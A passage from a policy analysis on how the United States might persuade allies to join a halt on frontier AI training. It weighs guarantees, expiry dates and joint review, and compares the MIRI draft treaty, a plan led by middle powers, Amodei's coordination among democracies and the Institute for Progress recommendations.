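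| Joint review of the evidence | A low estimate of the danger (p) | It takes time and may expose secrets |
| Equal treatment of American firms | Suspicion that the halt protects the leader | Equal rules still preserve the leader's rank |
| Fixed expiry date | Legal and political cost (K), and fear of a permanent freeze | Developers can simply wait |

Shared access could mean letting an ally's researchers and public services use, under supervision, a model that the halt has kept off the market. This would narrow the practical gap between the countries without any new training. However, after Washington restricted British testing in September, an ally would want a written commitment to that access.

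A revenue guarantee should cover losses that an auditor can check, such as rent on idle machines or cancelled contracts, because nobody can verify what a laboratory would have earned from a model it never trained. A compute guarantee would reserve chips for the ally's laboratories to use when the halt ends. That might cost Washington less than cash, but development would also restart faster and with more laboratories taking part.

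Joint review works best if allied experts see the evidence before the order and again at each renewal. Equal treatment should cover the restart as well as the halt, so that American laboratories don't get a week's head start. The French ruling on the TikTok block suggests that an end date would help an ally defend the halt to judges as well as voters. The end date helps most if extending the halt requires the ally's consent.

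These offers would do little to prevent free-riding by a country with no AI industry, such as Portugal. Washington could leave such countries out until a developer showed signs of moving there.

Several modest offers can together replace one large payment. Suppose joint review convinces the baseline ally that the American warning is sincere and raises its p from 2% to 2.4%, making mirroring worth €12bn. A clear statute with an expiry date lowers K from €5bn to €2.6bn, and a guarantee covers €6bn of its firms' losses. The ally now gains €12bn + €6bn = €18bn and pays €15bn + €2.6bn = €17.6bn, so it narrowly agrees. None of the three changes would have been enough alone.

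### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed published plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

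The United States and China would lead as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all other states. Reluctant states would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face sanctions if they still refused.

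Access to chips is much of the inducement to join. Members would normally be allowed to sell chips to each other but not to non-members. This resembles the Montreal trade rules, but the agreement has no comparable fund for those who lose by joining. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the commentary on the draft says members could stop this too. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or even bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence, inside or outside the agreement. The commentary describes being able to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join, but many allies would call it a threat.

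An ally would find some of its objections answered. American laboratories would have to stop too, inspectors would check them, and the Council's members would pay for the regular budget. Its other objections would get stronger:

- Existing models could stay in use, so American companies could go on selling models that nobody else was allowed to match. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the plan's costs, but a French minister might think the plan preserved it.
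- Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus even between members. The Netherlands would be giving China a veto over ASML's exports to South Korea.
- Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to agree unanimously. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself.

The agreement tries to make up for the last of these with whistleblower protection and with separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts, which few allies could match. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the chips would still exist, a country that cheated might build superintelligence before others could stop it. They think strong verification would be enough, and they allow the Council to cap chip production, but they concede that destroying the chips would give more warning.

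Their estimates of timing are more encouraging for allies' participation. In 2025 they thought that an American pause alone would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would buy perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. If that is still roughly right, the United States and China could start without every ally and spend the following year negotiating with France and South Korea. The plan allows for stages, beginning with transparency measures. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full version doesn't exist.

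### Plans that start with middle powers

Other proposals would begin without the superpowers. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens suggest that countries such as Canada, Germany and South Korea start an agreement among themselves. Members would refuse to develop superintelligence and would restrict trade with countries that kept pursuing it. The pressure would grow with each new member until the United States and China preferred to join.

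This plan answers the suspicion that a halt protects the leader, because the followers would write the rules. Most of them would also give up little, since they have little frontier AI. But their early commitments would remove very little danger while the American and Chinese laboratories kept working. The members would also have to threaten the country that supplies their chips and, in many cases, their defence. The plan might work better as preparation for an American halt. A group that had already agreed on its terms could offer to mirror the halt as a bloc, and would get more in return than its members could separately.

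### Amodei's coordination among democracies

Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would help with repeated play, because inspectors inside a laboratory could report cheating in weeks instead of years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants regulation to cover every American frontier company, including the unwilling ones, and companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. His summary of the three steps includes nothing for a country whose companies are behind.

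American critics share some of Europe's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition worsens the risks but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would crush smaller rivals. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1bn over five years. The article is hostile to the whole plan, but an ally could reasonably ask for its own government to choose at least some of the inspectors.

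China is the larger difficulty. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind supply chains and export controls. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar complaint about the September plan and said it would exclude China from governing AI. In November Amodei still wanted to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. Under the weakest-link rule, an ally has little reason to halt alongside other democracies if China carries on. The MIRI draft solves this by giving China a veto, which many allies would find even less acceptable.

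The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a more limited measure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the AI they already have. One criterion is that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. G would be smaller than under a halt, as with a speed limit, so an ally would be easier to persuade. But Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing is worth its drawbacks, and they also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

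The offers that would reassure allies may meet opposition in the United States. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, warns that a multinational regime could bring in foreign limits on what AI systems may say. A president who gave France or Germany a vote on when an American halt should end would face that objection at home, and the allies would have to consider whether the next president would keep the promise.
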